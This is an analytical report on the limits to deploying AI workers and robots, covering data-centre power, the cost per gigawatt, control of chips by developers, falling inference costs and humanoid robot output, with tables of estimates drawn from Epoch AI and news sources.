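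Some data centers already generate their own power. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, started on its own gas turbines and was to connect to the grid later. xAI rented gas generators before it had a grid connection. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* reports that slow grid access is leading many developers to consider sites with their own generators and batteries. DIGITIMES expects fuel cells to supply more of this power, because suppliers can install them within months and they turn up to 60% of the gas's energy into electricity, compared with 31% to 36% for turbines. Oracle plans to use 2.45 GW of fuel cells at one project, which is a large order for Bloom Energy, the leading maker. Bloom is aiming for 2 to 5 GW of production capacity, so fuel cells will not supply 100 GW soon.

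Construction times also support Epoch's side. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, no longer than the fastest chip fabs take. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said its installation time fell from about three months to "within weeks" during 2025, whereas chips would be piling up in warehouses if sites were waiting for electricity. That is only one company, but in January 2026 TSMC's chief executive also ranked wafers ahead of electricity as the bottleneck. For 2025 and 2026, chips look like the tighter limit overall, though the availability of power determines where they go and sometimes delays installation.

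This could change by 2028, depending on how fast chip output grows. At the end of September 2026, chipmakers were selling about 37 million H100-equivalents a year, which need about 45 GW of new capacity annually at Blackwell's efficiency. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year while efficiency improved by 40%, the capacity needed each year would grow 1.8-fold, to about 80 GW in late 2027 and 145 GW in late 2028. GE Vernova and Siemens plan to make about 54 GW of turbines in 2028 for all their customers. If chip output grew only 1.6-fold a year, the chips would need about 60 GW in late 2028, which the United States and its partners might manage by combining gas, solar and flexible demand. Epoch's argument works for 100 GW, but if chip sales kept growing at their recent rate, the chips would soon need more than that.

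Politics could bring the limit forward. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition in the United States as tightening constraints. China has the opposite problem. It connected 429 GW of new power in 2024, about ten times the American total according to Caroline Wang, an analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal, but it lacks the chips to use it. (Wind and solar made up 83% of the addition, and they produce much less than their rated capacity over a year.)

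### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's power article uses a cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of data centre. Estimates for Abilene are consistent with that. Epoch AI puts the cost of the planned 1.2 GW site at $32 billion, while Works in Progress expects well over $40 billion. DIGITIMES gives projections of $80 to $100 billion for future "gigawatt-scale" sites, though some of those may be larger than one gigawatt.

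The cost is lower than those totals suggest when spread over the life of the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, including construction, servers, staff and taxes. That rises to $13 billion if the servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of the $8.5 billion, or 7%, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load of 71%. Tripling the price of power would raise the yearly cost by only 14%, which is why Epoch expects AI companies to pay whatever it takes to get electricity sooner.

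One gigawatt of computing equipment holds about 480,000 Blackwell GPUs, enough for 14 million AI workers at the rough rate. Each worker would cost about $600 a year to house, power and run. If a chip could run only a tenth as many workers, each would cost $6,000 a year, still far below an American salary. These figures leave out the cost of developing the model and the owner's profit, but they suggest that if AI could do the work, the wages saved would pay for the hardware many times over.

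The difficulty is raising the money before the AI can do the work. Building 100 GW at $30 billion per GW would cost $3 trillion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that capital spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output and about 3% of America's. The hyperscalers, the large cloud companies that do most of the building, have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year and now put most of their operating profits into it. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, mostly to rent it from those companies.

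Spending ten times as much would take nearly 10% of world output. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, including in houses, roads and factories, so AI would absorb more than a third of all investment. Annual sales of computing power could grow tenfold with a smaller rise in spending if the growth were gradual, because AI chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Over five years, chips would become 3.7 times as cost-effective, so spending would have to rise only 2.7-fold. Over two years, it would have to rise about sixfold.

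### Chips with other jobs

A chip that is powered and paid for may still not be free to run workers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power about equally between serving users and research and development in 2025, while research took the larger share in 2024. Most of the research share goes to experiments, and some goes to training the models that users see. Across the industry, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's power.

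Inference also includes work unrelated to AI workers. In mid-2025, Meta used around half of its AI computing to run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, part of which rents chips to outside customers.

Idle time further reduces the computing power available for AI workers. The 71% average load in Epoch's cost model measures electricity use, so it is only a rough guide to how busy the chips are. But if a third to a half of computing power went to inference and those chips were busy 71% of the time, only 24% to 36% of the total would be running AI workers. The world's chips could then have supported 65 to 95 million workers in mid-2026, rather than 270 million. A billion workers would need 280 to 420 GW of data centres at Blackwell's efficiency.

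The owners could change these proportions. A company whose AI could do most office jobs would have good reason to take chips away from advertising, and it could fill quiet hours with work that isn't urgent. It would be more reluctant to cut research while rivals were still improving their models, and some of its AI workers would be doing research.

Control of the chips is spread widely too. Epoch AI published estimates in September 2026 for the five developers it believes have the most computing power:

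| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is among the more certain ones because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI is much less sure about DeepMind and Meta, since their parent companies don't reveal how much of their hardware goes to the AI labs. The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch thinks were in operation.

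OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI account for 3.5 million of these. Epoch estimates that the three used 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, a range that reflects uncertainty about the total. Their share is near 20% if chips take three months to install and near 30% if they take six, because a longer delay means fewer of the chips sold were running. Epoch thinks much of the remaining computing goes to smaller developers, open models and AI for images, biology and robotics.

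The leading laboratories have grown faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* projected that the leading American developer would go from 10–15% of the world total to perhaps 15–20% in 2026 and 2027. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and keep quadrupling their computing power each year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would hold all the world's computing power in less than three and a half years.

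After that, a laboratory could keep quadrupling its computing power each year only if the whole industry's computing power quadrupled too. If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, capital spending would have to roughly triple annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise, the laboratories could still add chips every year and train better models on them, but their combined computing power could grow no faster than the world's supply of chips.

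## Does better software remove the need for more chips?

A company that can't buy more chips can still get more work out of the ones it has. The rough figure of 30 AI workers per Blackwell GPU is for particular models running on 2026 software, and developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less arithmetic and memory. If these improvements come fast enough, a chip shortage might not last long.

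### How the same chip comes to run more workers

One way to do the same work with fewer chips is to use small models that match older, larger ones. In distillation, a developer has a leading model write out its reasoning on many problems, then trains a smaller model to imitate that reasoning.

Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that result with about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold rather than ninefold.

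Lower precision saves memory. Kimi K2.6 uses 4 bits per parameter and fills three Blackwell GPUs. At 16 bits, it would fill eleven, and the rack would have to fetch four times as much data at each step. Precision can't go much lower, because 4 bits can represent only 16 different values.

Kimi K2.6's mixture-of-experts design cuts the arithmetic for each token to about a thirtieth of what using every parameter would take, but the chips still need enough memory to hold all one trillion parameters.

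Compressing the KV cache saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Models normally store separate keys and values for every attention head. Kimi K2.6 instead stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer and works from that. Epoch AI estimates that this makes attention take three to four times as much arithmetic while the model is writing. The tradeoff is usually worthwhile because memory is what slows writing down.

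These savings don't simply multiply. An agent with a very long prompt, whose speed depends on reading the cache, gains little from cheaper arithmetic.

### How fast the cost is falling

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at a given time and calculated the full cost, including all the tokens used. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 answered about 81% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

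The cost fell by 50–52% a quarter in mathematics and 39–43% in games. It tended to fall fastest just after a model first reached a given score. The average decline was 66% a quarter at that point (which would be 75-fold over a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (less than fivefold a year). Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first developer to reach a new level can charge extra until rivals catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, which doesn't free any chips.

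Some of the fall in costs may also come from developers training models for the tests. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that costs fell faster on benchmarks without randomised elements, which are easier to train for. Few customers switch to the cheapest model whenever a new one appears.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a somewhat slower fall in price, of 5- to 10-fold a year, on benchmarks that included software engineering. AI chips deliver only about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so most of a 5- to 13-fold fall must come from other sources, mainly better models and software, hardware better suited to inference, and lower margins.

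Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a fall of only about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu combined thousands of benchmark scores into one capability number per model and fitted this equation to the list prices:

**log of price per token = constant + β × capability + month effect**

Here β is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects show how prices changed for models of equal capability. The price of any one model fell by 7% a year. The rest of the decline came from new models that offered more capability for about the same price. The central estimate ranged from 29% to 59% a year, depending on which benchmarks Zhu included and how the calculation handled errors in the capability scores.

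The gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold exists partly because the studies count different models. Zhu covers all the models on sale, while Epoch follows the cheapest one that is good enough. But looking only at cheap models doesn't close the gap. Among models in the top quarter of capability as of January 2025, the lowest price in Zhu's data fell about 2.3-fold a year. Another reason for the gap is that the price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model needs. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token roughly tripled while the cost of the result fell threefold.

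The size of the fall also depends on how models are weighted. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found a sevenfold fall when every model counted equally and a 21-fold fall when the most used models counted more.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but withdrew the result in a revision of the paper. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so they couldn't show whether models had been using fewer tokens over time. The revised estimates are consistent with anything from a large fall to a large rise.

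The cost of a finished task is the better measure for counting AI workers, because a job that needs less computing leaves chips available for other work. The 5- to 13-fold estimates are therefore more relevant than Zhu's, though answering an exam question is a poor proxy for doing a job.

Epoch AI found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. This reflects better hardware, not better models. NVIDIA similarly claims that a GB300 rack can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s when both use DeepSeek V4 Pro, although this is a vendor's figure for one model. Better models would add to these gains.

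| Estimate | What stays the same | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Benchmark score, using the cheapest model | 13-fold cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold cheaper |
| Zhu, all models | Capability, priced per token | 1.7-fold cheaper (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Zhu, individual models | The model | 1.07-fold cheaper |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | The agent's request | 4.6-fold more capacity |

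Starting from spending is safer than multiplying 4.6 by 13, which would count the hardware gains twice because better hardware also lowers prices. If chips deliver 30% more computing per dollar, 2.6-fold growth in computing power takes about twice the money. With each dollar buying 5 to 13 times as much work, the number of AI workers of a fixed ability would grow 10- to 26-fold a year. At that rate, the 270 million workers that the world's chips could have run in mid-2026 would become a billion in five to seven months. But they would be no more able than the models of mid-2026, which can't do most whole jobs.

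### Is demand growing faster than supply?

More efficient software ends a chip shortage only if demand grows more slowly than the amount of work the chips can do. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and Exponential View, a technology research firm, put the total for all providers at about 5 billion.

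Those totals were small compared with what the chips could theoretically do. They probably include input tokens as well as output. If prompts are 8,000 tokens long and answers 1,000, only one token in nine is output, and the world total would be about 560 million output tokens a second, or 3% of the 20 billion that Epoch calculated for the Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025.

The practical margin was much narrower. In SemiAnalysis's short-prompt test, a GB300 wrote about a fifth as many tokens as Epoch's model predicted, and perhaps 24–36% of computing power is running inference at any moment. Applying both corrections leaves 1 to 1.4 billion output tokens a second, roughly twice the demand. If demand kept growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in less than a year. (Older chips would delay this somewhat.)

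Epoch also estimated how many tokens would be needed if other software engineers used AI as heavily as those at the largest technology companies. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI daily. If all the daily users matched either the average Meta employee or Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell GPUs could generate 6 billion tokens a second with prompts of 25,000 tokens, but only 500 million with new prompts of 128,000. The top of the demand range is far above current use because it assumes that every daily user spends the most Apple allows some of its engineers to spend.

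Epoch AI acknowledges that none of these proxies is very good. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the tokens are, and providers changed their prices during the period. Better efficiency could raise demand for large models by making new uses affordable, or lower it by letting small models take over existing uses. A provider that counts an agent's cached prompt again at every step can also report tenfold growth in tokens when the work has grown much less.

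Later evidence is mixed. Epoch had predicted that a shortage would push up the price of tokens from large models, but PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen token prices within six weeks. Anthropic had already rationed computing in another way, by lowering its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraging them to work at other times. In Zhu's data, capability-adjusted prices stopped falling between January and July 2026, as they might in a shortage, but seven months is too short to be sure.

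Demand from heavy users is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the coding-agent use of OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month, though these users are unusual because they work for the supplier. Companies are also still buying more capacity. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. Supply looks tight, especially for agents with long prompts, but there isn't yet a shortage severe enough to raise prices across the market.

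### Cheap old ability and scarce new ability

Software would soon make today's AI plentiful if customers were satisfied with it. According to Stanford's AI Index, cited by PYMNTS, the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 in about two years. Customers mostly responded by moving to better models and giving them longer jobs, rather than by using GPT-3.5-level models to do hundreds of times as much. Quilici and colleagues report that agents with long prompts now account for most inference traffic. Developers also need chips to train the better models. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch estimate that the cost of training leading language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

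Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has argued that the cost of running the best models will remain a burden. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a shift from using more computing to train models to using more to run them. In a separate essay, Ord examined reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. He thinks this method helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so a customer gets the benefit only by paying for more tokens.

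He supported this with two charts that OpenAI published of its o1 model's accuracy on a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computing to run the model (inference), but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much to train it by reinforcement learning. The gain from training was about half as large, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference would take about 10,000 times the training (100 × 100). A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model.

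Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that the first AI able to do them will be expensive to run. He mainly objects that the expense doesn't last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 to run for the job, a 10-fold annual drop would cut that to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. He also thinks the charts are weak evidence, because OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes and better reinforcement learning methods have appeared since.

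Denain concedes that the fall in cost could slow. Models may need some minimum number of parameters to work well as agents, and heavily distilled models seem to fail more easily outside the benchmarks they do well on.

Ord and Denain can both be right, because Ord describes the newest tasks and Denain follows one task over time. Each task gets cheaper, but customers keep adding new, expensive ones.

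The number of AI workers depends on the cost of replacing an hour of human work. A job that takes a person a week should use more tokens than one that takes an hour, but this alone doesn't reduce the number of workers a chip can run. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, makes this distinction in reply to Ord in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. In another article, Redwood compares the cost of AI with the cost of human labour at each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. The ratio has not risen from one leading model to the next. Even when Redwood capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. Ord had found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising. If Redwood is right, longer jobs haven't reduced the number of workers per chip so far, at least in the mostly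 software work these tests cover.

An agent based on one of the best models takes far more hardware than one based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but open models soon catch up. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they were only four months behind the best closed models. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights* also reports that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind. Older abilities could therefore spread well beyond the data centres to gaming computers, hundreds of millions of which aren't included in any count of AI accelerators.

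If the first AI able to do any remote job needed as much computing as a brain, an H100 could run about one worker. A 5- to 13-fold yearly fall in cost is roughly 4- to 10-fold without the improvement in chips, so the same H100 could run ten of those workers after one or two years. Until then, chips would limit how many jobs the AI could take over. After that, the shortage would continue only if customers preferred a few workers based on the newest model to many based on the old one. A company that processes invoices probably wouldn't, but one trying to design a drug before its competitors might.

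## How many robots are built today, and how many would physical work need?

Better software lets one chip run more AI workers, but physical work also needs robots. Factories made about 50 million robots in 2025, of which vacuum cleaners were the most common kind. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that year's output of five kinds of robot and the growth trend since 2022.

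| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoids have two arms and roughly human proportions, so in principle they could use tools and buildings designed for people. Quadrupeds walk on four legs and mostly do inspection and security work. Robotic arms usually stay in one place in a factory and repeat a programmed movement.

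If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, partly because it starts from so few robots. Raising output from a few hundred to a few thousand is much easier than raising it from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or publicity, since the robots can't yet do much useful work, and that demand will probably run out long before output reaches millions a year. The trend still deserves some weight, because makers have invested little in automated production lines so far and could invest much more if humanoids became useful. Quadrupeds are a better guide, since customers already use them for real work.

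The slow growth trend for arms may be out of date. According to 24 Chasa's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%* (2026), China made 794,781 industrial robots in the first nine months of 2026, 29% more than a year earlier. This count is more than Epoch's figure for the whole world in 2025, so the Chinese statistic must include other machines. But 29% growth is well above the 9% a year that doubling every eight years implies.

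### Humanoid output in 2026

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, up from 5,100 in the same months of 2025, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Chinese industry bodies claim far higher numbers for China alone. One reports over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and another reports more than 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

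The disagreement is partly about which robots count as humanoids. AgiBot, the largest maker, sells some models with a human-like upper body on wheels, and its rival Unitree objects to counting them, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Counts also depend on whether they include all robots made or only those delivered. Unitree made more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and delivered more than 5,500, while the consultancy Omdia counted 4,200 shipped.

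The lower totals for 2026 look more plausible. Counterpoint estimates that the two leaders, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about 16,700 humanoids between them, so a total of 40,000 would mean that the smaller makers together shipped more than both leaders combined. The table combines figures from Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global with Omdia's 2025 shipment figures, as reported in People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

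| Company | Humanoids shipped in 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,100 | 8,400–9,700 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | 5,900–7,000 |
| UBTech | 1,000 | About 970 |
| Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics | 150–500 each | Under 600 for all makers outside China |

The last entry follows from Smart Analytics Global's finding that Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the total. AgiBot has kept growing since then, and Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that it had built 20,000 robots in total by September.

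For the whole of 2026, Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoids and Smart Analytics Global about 60,000. Either would still be a doubling every six or seven months from Epoch's 16,000 for 2025. But Smart Analytics Global expects only half a million in 2030, which is a doubling about every 16 months after 2026. According to UDN's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%*, JPMorgan expects Unitree to sell 111,000 humanoids in 2028 with 21% of the market, which implies about 530,000 worldwide two years earlier than Smart Analytics Global expects a similar number. The bank raised its Unitree forecast from 41,000 after the company's chairman, Wang Xingxing, said a breakthrough in robots' abilities could come in one to three years, when he had previously said it might take ten. His estimate is weak evidence because he sells robots.

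Few of the new humanoids do work that would replace a manual worker. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, 34% went to entertainment, 27% to research and collecting training data, and 19% to guiding people in public places. Manufacturing took 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, or about 3,900 robots together. Smart Analytics Global says that more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, but it may be counting entertainment and guiding as commercial, since Counterpoint's shares for everything except research and data collection also add up to about 70%.

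Liao (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that even the factory robots are often on trial lines. Chinese regulators have slowed stock market listings of humanoid robot makers while they examine whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real demand, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*.

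### Tesla's targets

Companies' targets have been a poor guide to output, and Tesla's have been furthest off. TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted the company would make 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025. Omdia's range of 150 to 500 shipments is at most a tenth of that. Tesla has kept its robots for its own use, so a count of shipments could miss some, but probably not thousands.

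Musk's target for 2026 was about 50,000 Optimus robots. In its second-quarter report, Tesla said it was still building the Optimus line in Fremont, California, where it used to make the Model S and Model X. Production there started only in October, and Tesla gave neither a unit count nor a price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The line would have to make 5,000 robots a week from the first day to reach 50,000 in the remaining ten weeks of the year.

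Musk now hopes to reach 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That would be about a million a year, the capacity Tesla designed the Fremont line for. Tesla has announced a second line in Texas with a capacity of 10 million a year. In October 2025 Musk planned to show a new version of Optimus in February or March 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026) reports that Tesla still hadn't shown it publicly by October 2026.

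Many of the first robots won't do paid work. Yi (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to produce training data, and that deliveries to other companies should begin around the end of 2027. Agility also has a gap between plans and output, on a smaller scale. Its factory makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, and its target is 10,000.

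### What robots can do unaided

A robot replaces a worker only if it can do the job without someone steering it. Most industrial robots follow a fixed script, and people control some humanoids remotely. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviews the evidence on 14 tasks, considering only robots that sense, decide and act for themselves.

| Task | Robot or developer | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
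|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading boxes | Boston Dynamics' Stretch | Over 99% | Faster |
| Folding napkins | DYNA Robotics | 99.4% | 60% |
| Sorting packages | Figure | 95% | 25% |
| Threading shoelaces | ByteDance | 83% | 20% |
| Folding jeans | Physical Intelligence | 75% | 10% or less |
| Precise tasks such as turning a key | Physical Intelligence | 52% on average | 20% for the key |

The developers produced most of these figures themselves, in settings they chose. The figure for Stretch comes from interviews with roboticists.

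A robot that has a 95% chance of getting each step right will finish a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. Being able to recover from mistakes helps a lot, and Figure's robot recovered from its errors during an hour of sorting packages.

The harder problem is transfer, which means using a skill with new objects or in a new place without retraining. Most demonstrations don't test it. Physical Intelligence's robot turned the key correctly before it had looked at the keyhole, which suggests the developers had trained it on that particular lock. The best results are for housework. One of the company's models, trained on data from about 104 homes, could tidy bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though often not on the first try. Another folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home.

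Warehouses avoid much of this difficulty because the owner can set up the space to suit the robot. Moving around is also easier than handling things, since a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. Robots already deliver food in several cities, and thousands of self-driving trucks haul rock in mines. By contrast, in the best attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture, a robot held planks while a person drove in the screws, and no general-purpose robot had made a pasta dish or a salad.

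### Robots for each worker

Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they suggest that a robot could make up for some of this by working 20 hours a day. The number of human working days one robot does in a day is:

**human-equivalent days = hours active × speed compared with a person ÷ 8**

A robot active for 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does about 0.8 of a person's 8-hour day of work (20 × ⅓ ÷ 8). At a tenth of human speed, it does 0.25. The table applies these rates to a billion manual workers, roughly half the world's total.

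| Speed compared with a person | Human-equivalent days per robot | Robots to replace a billion workers |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 2.5 | 400 million |
| 60% | 1.5 | 670 million |
| One third | 0.8 | 1.2 billion |
| One fifth | 0.5 | 2 billion |
| One tenth | 0.25 | 4 billion |

At current robot speeds, replacing a billion workers would take 1.2 to 4 billion robots. The roughly 3,900 humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 could do the work of 1,000 to 3,200 people, but only if they worked 20 hours a day at tasks they could handle. Even if production reached the 75 million a year implied by the doubtful six-month trend, the total ever built would be only about 100 million by 2031.

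Robots that also worked at weekends would reduce the requirement to between 0.9 and 2.9 billion. But 20 hours a day is optimistic for a walking robot. The best quadrupeds run for about two hours on a battery, and if a humanoid spent as long charging as working, it would be active for only 12 hours a day. The requirement would then be 2 to 6.7 billion. Swapping batteries would avoid most of that loss. Many jobs, such as serving lunch, exist only at certain hours, and a robot doing one of them can't make up for being slow by working at night.

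If a tenth of the robots were out for repair at any time, the number needed would rise from between 1.2 and 4 billion to between 1.3 and 4.4 billion. Retirement matters more, because factories would have to keep replacing retired robots. If robots lasted five years, keeping 1.2 billion in service would take 240 million new ones a year, about five times the number of robots of all five kinds made in 2025. Keeping 4 billion in service would take 800 million a year. If robots lasted ten years, both figures would halve. Nobody yet knows how long a humanoid lasts in daily use, and Musk names wear as one of the problems Tesla still has to solve.

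Specialised machines could greatly reduce the number of robots needed. Rivière and Denain find that a humanoid is rarely the best robot for an industrial task, and Stretch already unloads boxes faster than a person does. If machines like that did half of the work and each replaced five people, the world would need 100 million of them, plus 0.6 to 2 billion general-purpose robots for the rest. But a specialised machine stands idle when nobody needs its one task, as a strawberry-picking robot would in winter.

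Faster robots would also reduce the number needed. Many of today's robots move slowly because of how they plan and correct their movements, so software might be enough to speed them up. At human speed, 400 million robots would be enough. Money would still be a limit, because at the price of about $20,000 that Musk has suggested for Optimus, those robots would cost $8 trillion, eight times what companies are spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

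### Where a robot's computing happens

A walking robot computes its balance on board, because it has to make corrections within a small fraction of a second and can't risk falling over whenever its internet connection drops. Planning can wait a second or two, so a model in a data centre can do it. Figure's robots already call OpenAI's models over the internet to help keep track of a task, and Musk has described Grok, xAI's language model, as the future coordinator for Optimus.

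The models on board robots tend to be small. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), developers use them for understanding commands and recognising objects because they already do both well enough. But each robot still needs its own processor and can't share it the way AI workers share a GPU.

Some of those processors will come from the same factories as AI accelerators. Tesla is developing its AI5 chip with Samsung and TSMC and plans to put it in Optimus from April 2027. If a wafer yielded 100 robot processors, building a million robots a year would take 10,000 wafers, or about 0.3% of the advanced wafers made in 2025. Building 240 million robots a year would take 2.4 million wafers, or more than 60% of that supply.

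Memory could be just as scarce. On-board computers generally use ordinary DRAM, which doesn't need CoWoS packaging but does compete with HBM for wafers. If each robot had 100 GB, the memory for 240 million robots would take about as many wafers as the HBM for 21 to 28 million B300 GPUs, not far below the 33 million Blackwell GPUs that a billion AI workers would need. So robots hardly compete with AI workers for chips at today's scale, or even at Tesla's target for 2027, but a workforce of a billion robots would compete with them heavily.

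The amount of data-centre computing robots need depends on how often they use large models. If 1.2 billion robots each used as much computing as one AI worker, they would need 40 million Blackwell GPUs. They would need far fewer if each robot used a large model only to get a new plan once every few minutes.

Developers also need data-centre chips to train robots. Tesla aims to have 400 megawatts of training hardware for its cars and Optimus robots by the end of 2026. At 2.9 kilowatts per GPU, that is about 140,000 Blackwell GPUs, which could otherwise run 4 million AI workers.

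Most robot training has been much smaller than that. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest robot models for manipulation (handling objects) typically trained with about 1% of the computing used for leading AI models in other fields. Epoch estimated the training computation of 26 models that developers had tested on real robots, fitted a trend to the largest ones, and compared it with the trend for the largest AI models of any kind. The estimates include the training of any language or vision model built into the robot's model. Training on robot data alone used even less computing. The largest such training used about 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/5,000 of what xAI used for Grok 4.

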